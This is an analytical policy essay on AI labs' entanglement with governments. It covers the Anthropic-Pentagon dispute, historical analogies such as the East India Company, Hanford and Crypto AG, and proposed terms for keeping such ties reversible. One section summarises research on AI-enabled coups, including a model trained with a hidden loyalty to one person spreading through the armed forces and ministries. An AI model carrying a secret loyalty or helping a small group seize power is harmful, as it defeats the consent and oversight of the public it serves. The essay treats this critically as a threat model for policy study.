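Governments could also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Benson Pham writes in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* that Chinese models have narrowed the performance gap with American ones from years to months, and that Chinese open-weight models account for a growing share of global use. Suppose open models could take over four-fifths of a ministry's AI work at once, and replacing the rest took a year. By the estimate applied earlier to SpaceX, the ministry would lose the equivalent of about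 five weeks of AI work if its lab withdrew. The loss could be larger for an American agency, which would hesitate to use a Chinese model for secret work. It could be even larger in cyber operations, where being a few months behind can decide who finds a flaw first.

A trained model is also a file that its owner can copy. Anthropic could not switch off a version of Claude that the Pentagon already had, whereas SpaceX can cut off Starlink in a day. An agency that keeps an old copy, though, has to manage without new versions or the lab's engineers. Because models are easy to copy, they are also easy to steal, which gives officials a reason to demand more secrecy.

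These differences reduce dependence a good deal but do little for accountability, because having four labs to choose from does not help a legislator find out what any of them is doing. Competition can even make it harder for a company to resist an improper request. ITT gave in to the Army in 1945 after hearing that it would be the only holdout, and Farben executives argued for joining one of the regime's projects because they feared losing business to a rival. In 2026 the Pentagon could punish Anthropic because other labs were available.

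AI labs therefore mostly share the conditions of the past cases, though there is real doubt about whether the number of suppliers is comparable. The claim that nothing cancels the effects of these conditions is too strong for dependence, but it holds up well for accountability.

### When soldiers and officials are no longer needed

Ties with AI labs could also be more dangerous than any earlier ones, because a small group that controlled AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would not need their consent to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument. Anyone who has tried to seize power illegally has needed many other people to cooperate, and those people have sometimes refused. Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Berlin in March 1920 collapsed within days because workers went on strike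 and civil servants would not carry out his orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government or a company's chief executive could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model during training, and the model could then spread through the armed forces and ministries. Or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for planning, persuasion or cyberattack. Close ties between a lab and a state would make all three easier, because those ties bring together the people who train the models and the people who command the forces.

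The East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men by 1803, most of them Indian, and a rebellion by many such soldiers in 1857 ended the company's rule. Governments have also been able to unwind ties between firms and states partly because the staff were willing to work for someone else. The Hanford engineers moved to General Electric, and the East India Company's civil servants moved to the Crown. If AI models did that work, a new operator would need the right to use them and the knowledge to run them.

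The argument has weaknesses. AI models in 2026 cannot run an army, and a government would have to put them into weapons, police forces and ministries on a huge scale before anyone could stage a coup without human cooperation. Legislators could see much of this deployment in budgets and forbid it. Rival factions would probably have their own AI, and developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument is a forecast based on how past coups failed and has less support than the claims about secrecy.

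Both sides in the Anthropic dispute had a point. The two uses that Anthropic refused, autonomous killing and mass surveillance, would help someone rule without consent. The Pentagon objected to a private company keeping a say over military systems, and Davidson and his colleagues warn that a company could secretly shape a model's loyalties.

### Champions, partnership and weak states

In an op-ed, the historian Susannah Glickman and the AI Now Institute's two directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, oppose government promotion of national champions. They argue that AI companies use the race with China to make any restraint on them look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. AT&T used a similar tactic in 1953, when it drafted a defence secretary's warning that breaking up the company would harm the nation. The record on competitiveness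 is mixed. AT&T's monopoly paid for Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor, but a newcomer, not the Air Force's sole supplier, developed cheap reusable rockets.

Pham argues in the Hamiltonian Journal for closer ties, because no single firm can secure the power stations, grid connections and long-term finance that advanced AI needs, and American governments have met such needs before through partnership. The War Production Board of the Second World War directed about $185 billion of arms output under industry executives and dissolved in November 1945. SEMATECH, a research consortium of fourteen chipmakers, got half of its $200 million annual budget from the Defense Department, and its board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money. Pham proposes a similar consortium for AI, with a private majority on its board, independent audits, a ban on products of its own, and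 a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue it.

He takes the risk of capture seriously and opposes choosing a single winner, so he and AI Now disagree less about monopoly than about public support for the industry. Both of his examples ended on good terms, which strengthens the objection that people remember mostly the bad cases. But he credits SEMATECH directly with the recovery of American chipmaking, which also had other causes, including a 1986 trade agreement with Japan.

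His plan also undermines its own expiry date. He wants the consortium to last by giving utility states, defence districts and research universities a stake in it, and he describes the five-year vote as a chance to reaffirm that coalition. The War Production Board could close quickly because the war had ended and manufacturers wanted to go back to making cars. Few members of Congress would vote against a consortium that pays its supporters in most states.

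*Silicon Sovereigns* warns of the opposite danger, that states will have too little control. On this view, the most important divide is between the public and private sectors, and AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. Outside the European Union, governments have avoided new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and company lawyers have outmatched the government's in suits under existing law. Fewer contracts between labs and ministries would not give states more control, and might leave officials knowing even less about the technology.

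Events in 2026 support part of this view. The American government had no general licensing law for advanced models, yet officials could restrict Fable 5 without publishing evidence and cut Anthropic off from federal work for refusing a contract term. A state can lack the power to set rules for every lab and still be able to punish one. Giving officials more power would address that weakness but would not make them explain a decision like the one on Fable 5.

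## Terms that keep such ties reversible

Governments that want help from AI labs can write terms now that make it possible to leave later. A tie is reversible if the state and the company can each withstand the consequences of leaving, and if outsiders such as courts, legislators or competitors can force them to justify the tie or end it. The CIA could leave Crypto AG when it chose, but for nearly fifty years no outsider could make it leave. In 1772 Parliament could question the East India Company freely but could not let it fail.

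The table ranks eight measures by how often they let officials or outsiders act against a company. It gives most weight to cases where the company resisted or the state still needed it. With so few cases, neighbouring measures could easily swap ranks.

| Rank | Measure | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End dates | East India Company, 1813 and 1833; Hanford; Warp Speed | East India Company, 1744 |
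| 2 | Enforcers separate from promoters | AT&T, 1984; DuPont, 1952 | AT&T, 1956 |
| 3 | Spare suppliers | Hanford, 1946; Claude, 2026 | Emergent, 2021 |
| 4 | Contract terms that help a successor | Hanford, 1946 | Warp Speed, on later prices |
| 5 | Public terms | Telegraph companies, 1975 | Crypto AG, 1995 |
| 6 | Public stake | Anglo-Persian, against Shell | Anglo-Persian, in Iran |
| 7 | Government seat on the board | None | RCA, Anglo-Persian |
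| 8 | Partnership among allies | None | Crypto AG |

### End dates

A charter, licence or contract with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it, so the company has to argue for continuing. Parliament removed the East India Company's trading privileges when its charter came up for renewal, and DuPont left Hanford on a date it had negotiated in advance.

One of the five remedies Marcuzzi and Terzi propose for dependence on SpaceX is to use the government's purchasing power. They base it on the East India Company's charter renewals, which gave the state regular chances to extract concessions. But the concession was often cash. In 1744, during a war, Parliament extended the monopoly by fourteen years in return for a loan, and it could not end the monopoly without first repaying earlier loans. An end date does little to keep a tie reversible if the government can sell an early renewal or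 must repay large debts before it can leave.

A contract with an AI lab could rule out early renewal and cap the cost of ending it. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon ran for two years, but an official can renew such a contract without public debate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests that Congress should approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. It argues that soldiers and civil servants have always restrained presidents to some degree, and that AI could replace them. Approvals that lapsed after a few years would work like the old charters, though a Congress loyal to the president might still approve everything.

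### Enforcers that do not promote the industry

The Justice Department was able to sue DuPont and AT&T while the armed forces relied on both because the department itself bought nothing from them. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate reactors, tried to hide the results of a safety test.

The US Commerce Department risks repeating that conflict. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. In June 2026 the department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and later lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reports that in May the department agreed to give nine quantum computing firms $2 billion in return for shares. If it also held shares in an AI lab, it would be testing and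 restricting the products of a company it partly owned, along with those of that company's rivals.

Whoever assesses a threat should also be separate from those who build or buy the technology in question. The armed services' estimates of Soviet missiles tended to support their own budgets. Satellite photographs did most to correct those estimates, so an assessor needs evidence as well as independence. An assessor of AI needs its own access to the models, because otherwise it can only comment on what the labs report.

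### Amodei's outline and Sacks's charge

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a law that would provide such access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to improve AI models more slowly. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- outside testing and auditing;
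- independent evaluators who work inside the labs, with access like an employee's;
- speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors;
- a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole.

The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company, and he says a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

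Under a framework that Anthropic published in June, each lab would hire at least one evaluator that had no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop labs from choosing the most lenient. The evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at reactors, except that the commission employs its inspectors itself.

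David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief AI adviser and now co-chairs the White House's science council, thinks Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competition. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He has since said that it wants a "permissioning regime" in Washington for chips and models (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Axios reported in December that he had also called the November outline regulatory capture.

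Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens but doesn't require them to get permission beforehand (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's strict liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. Liability could protect ordinary customers, but it has worked badly for secret state work. The US government covered its nuclear contractors against claims, and judges dismissed most lawsuits over the National Security Agency's surveillance, often because the evidence was secret.

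Anthropic has a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei replied to Sacks in August that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down frontier companies.

Neither the motive nor the reply settles the matter by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress has not passed Amodei's law, so no policy has changed yet. Sacks is making a forecast, which four kinds of evidence would help test.

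The most direct term is how a bill treats rivals. Suppose a competitor is six months behind Anthropic, and each new generation of models brings a 90-day wait. If only Anthropic has to wait, the competitor catches up after two generations, but if both wait, Anthropic keeps its lead. A rule that bound every lab equally would suit the leader better than Amodei's reply implies, though it might still be the safest rule.

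Sacks blamed Anthropic in 2025 for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so researchers can test his claim by checking whether smaller firms raised less money or left the state after it passed. The charge would look stronger if Anthropic supported a federal bill with a much lower threshold.

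Drafts and meeting records would show who wrote a bill. The letter AT&T drafted for a defence secretary became good evidence only because the company's papers survived. Congress could therefore require officials to publish what the labs send them about a bill.

The last kind of evidence is independent testing of whether models can do the harmful things the labs warn of. If testers find that they cannot, the rules would burden the public somewhat and protect it from little. If testers find that they can, Sacks would have to show that liability would prevent the harm.

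Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes any federal override of state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. This counts a little against the charge that Anthropic mainly wants a uniform rule that costs little to comply with, because a company with that aim would probably accept a weaker law. However, a company can also benefit from strict rules if they burden its rivals.

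OpenAI's competing proposal is weaker than it looks. It would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a model, and that a company could release it if the agency missed the deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the agency's staffing. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

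Congress may soon take up the question. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, though the White House may resist. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### Spare suppliers and contracts a successor can take over

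Having a second supplier makes it cheaper for a state to leave its first. Marcuzzi and Terzi want governments to require a second supplier before they become dependent on one, even if the short-term cost is high. They cite the act of 1813, which opened the Indian trade only after the East India Company had been entrenching itself for decades.

The number of suppliers can mislead when they depend on the same facility, as Emergent's shared vaccine factory showed. All the leading AI labs rely on one chipmaker, TSMC. A useful test is whether a single failure could stop all the suppliers.

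Contract terms can also make it easier for a new supplier to take over. General Electric could take over Hanford quickly because the government owned the reactors. The equivalent for an AI system is a ministry owning its data, its test results and the software that connects the model to its other systems. Marcuzzi and Terzi likewise want purchasing contracts to protect competition, data access and interoperability (the ability of one company's product to work with another's).

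Governments can probably get such terms from space companies because the industry still needs public orders. AI labs hardly need them, so governments' main bargaining power over the labs lies in chips, electricity and export permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. That would be effective, but officials could use the same power to punish a lab that refused a contract, so the rule would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

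A more drastic option is to separate chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers, as American law once kept railways out of coal mining. A Vanderbilt University paper proposes this, along with more government-built AI. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, doubts both ideas because he thinks integration often hurts the companies that try it, and that money alone will not give the government enough skilled staff. But Amazon reportedly played a part in the Fable 5 restriction while it was Anthropic's host, investor and competitor, which is a reason to take separation seriously.

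### Publishing the terms

Outsiders cannot challenge terms they have not seen. The limits on Britain's veto over the Anglo-Persian Oil Company stayed secret for fifteen years, and the Pentagon has blacked out the "System Oversight" section of its agreement with OpenAI. Governments could publish each agreement's length, permitted uses and exit rights, and show the secret parts to the legislature's intelligence committees.

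California's law requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written a year after the law passed, argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere. But the law concerns the safety of models, and the public can learn little from it about a lab's agreements with an army.

Publicity is weaker than the other contract terms because it works only if someone acts on it. In 1975 exposure ended the telegraph companies' secret cooperation with the NSA because a Senate committee pursued the matter. The press reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged Crypto AG's machines, but the operation continued for more than twenty years afterward.

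### Public stakes in AI companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for about 433 million new shares, or roughly $20.50 each, according to PJ Media's *The Government Should Not Own Intel* (2025). It also received a five-year warrant to buy more shares, which depends on whether Intel keeps control of its foundry unit, the business that makes chips for other companies. According to FPRI (2025), a foreign policy institute, the money came from subsidies Congress had already set aside for chipmaking, and there was no emergency. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had taken a 15 per cent stake in MP Materials, a rare earth company.

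These deals are unusual in American history because they were made without an emergency. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that earlier rescues, including Lockheed's and Chrysler's, left private firms making most of the country's investment decisions. A rescue ends when the company recovers or fails, but the Intel stake has no natural end.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that "pieces" of the AI companies could go to the American public, which would become a partner in them. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he said later that month that this would make people rich. Officials had discussed a plan with OpenAI for more than a year, under which the company would donate shares to a fund that might pay households a dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the donation at 1 to 5 per cent.

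In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving a 5 per cent stake and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and it was unclear whether the other firms would agree, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

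A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, and a fund that paid out only its yearly returns would distribute far less. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 per cent of the leading AI companies. He had introduced a bill by mid-July, according to The American Spectator's *The Government Should Not Own the Means of Production in America* (2026). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, he will have to reintroduce it.

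The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) opposes all these plans. The free-market institute argues that a government should not be regulator, funder and investor at once. It calls the passivity of the Intel stake a "legal fiction" because managers want to please both shareholders and regulators, and here the government is both. Rivals would then compete against a firm backed by the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The institute accepts that China poses real security risks and that the United States needs to make chips at home.

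Britain's long ownership of BP supports part of this argument. The government remained a passive shareholder, but because it owned half the company, ministers had to explain to Parliament in 1929 why they would not make it cut petrol prices. A government that owned part of an AI lab would be in the same awkward position when deciding whether to restrict the lab's models. Britain also earned more than three times as much from taxing the company as from dividends. A tax on all AI companies could share the gains without giving the state a reason to favour one.

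In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership of the labs, but only if investors abandon them. They say that models are costly to train, lose their value within months and compete with free Chinese ones. Under their proposal, if the companies collapsed, the government would run their research like national laboratories and their data centres like water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee the research, and pay would fall to civil service levels. Three months later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Associated Press, so the condition was still far from being met.

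Public ownership has a worse record on accountability than Schneier and Sanders suggest. The government owned its nuclear weapons plants, yet neighbours waited decades to learn about some radioactive releases. But their proposal for publicly owned data centres has good support, because public ownership of the Hanford reactors made DuPont replaceable. A government that owned the computers could likewise replace the lab that used them. Their proposal for public research is more doubtful, since scientists who refused civil service pay could leave for a private lab.

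Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend that the state take only a minority stake, with some strategic rights and no control of daily business. The precedents they cite give this weak support. The Portuguese crown put up 80 per cent of its company's capital, and the French company, in which the king held a fifth, was eventually nationalised.

Government stakes in companies are easier to undo than critics fear, including one quoted in Stocklin's *America, the Hedge Fund* who sees a "ratchet effect" and wants Congress to ban them. Britain sold all its BP shares, and the US Treasury sold its stake in General Motors. Stakes are risky because a government may regulate a company more gently while it owns shares in it. A law that set a date for selling the shares, and barred the department holding them from regulating AI, would reduce that risk.

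### A representative on the board

Marcuzzi and Terzi also propose putting a government representative on the boards of companies that control critical infrastructure. They cite Richard Falkenrath, who suggested a similar arrangement in the Financial Times in May 2026 for companies of critical national importance, including SpaceX. They take the idea from the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general of Bengal. The governor-general worked in Calcutta, however, rather than in the East India Company's boardroom, and Parliament chose Warren Hastings, who was already the company's governor there. Parliament later impeached Hastings for abuses and acquitted him after a seven-year trial.

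The Board of Control, which Britain created in 1784 to supervise the East India Company, is a better model than the government representatives at BP and RCA. It let ministers outside the company read the company's papers and rewrite its orders. The British government's directors at BP had a veto but never used it, and the admiral who attended RCA's meetings could speak but not vote. A government representative at an AI lab would need access to its military contracts and a duty to report to legislators, because officials who buy the lab's models may prefer not to hear bad news.

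### Working with allies

Marcuzzi and Terzi's remaining remedy is for allied governments to coordinate their buying so that at least one alternative to SpaceX survives. They say each of their remedies has a precedent from the age of the chartered companies, but they give none for this one. They also doubt that allies now trust one another enough to do it.

Belfield goes much further, proposing that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train the most advanced models together at a few heavily secured sites. He argues that this partnership would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by big technology companies or a single state. It would start with a pilot project and attract more investment only as results justified it. It would then absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

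Three other institutions in his plan would provide the safeguards. National regulators would assess the risks of large training runs, and might eventually have to approve them in advance. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would check the regulators' work. Countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects the plan to take years or decades, and it assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power.

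The pilot stage is reversible because any member could stop paying before much had changed. Absorbing the other projects would remove the alternative suppliers that have made past exits possible. After England's two East India companies merged in 1709, the combined company was much harder to replace than either had been.

Allies may not restrain one another either. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service owned Crypto AG together, and neither exposed the other.
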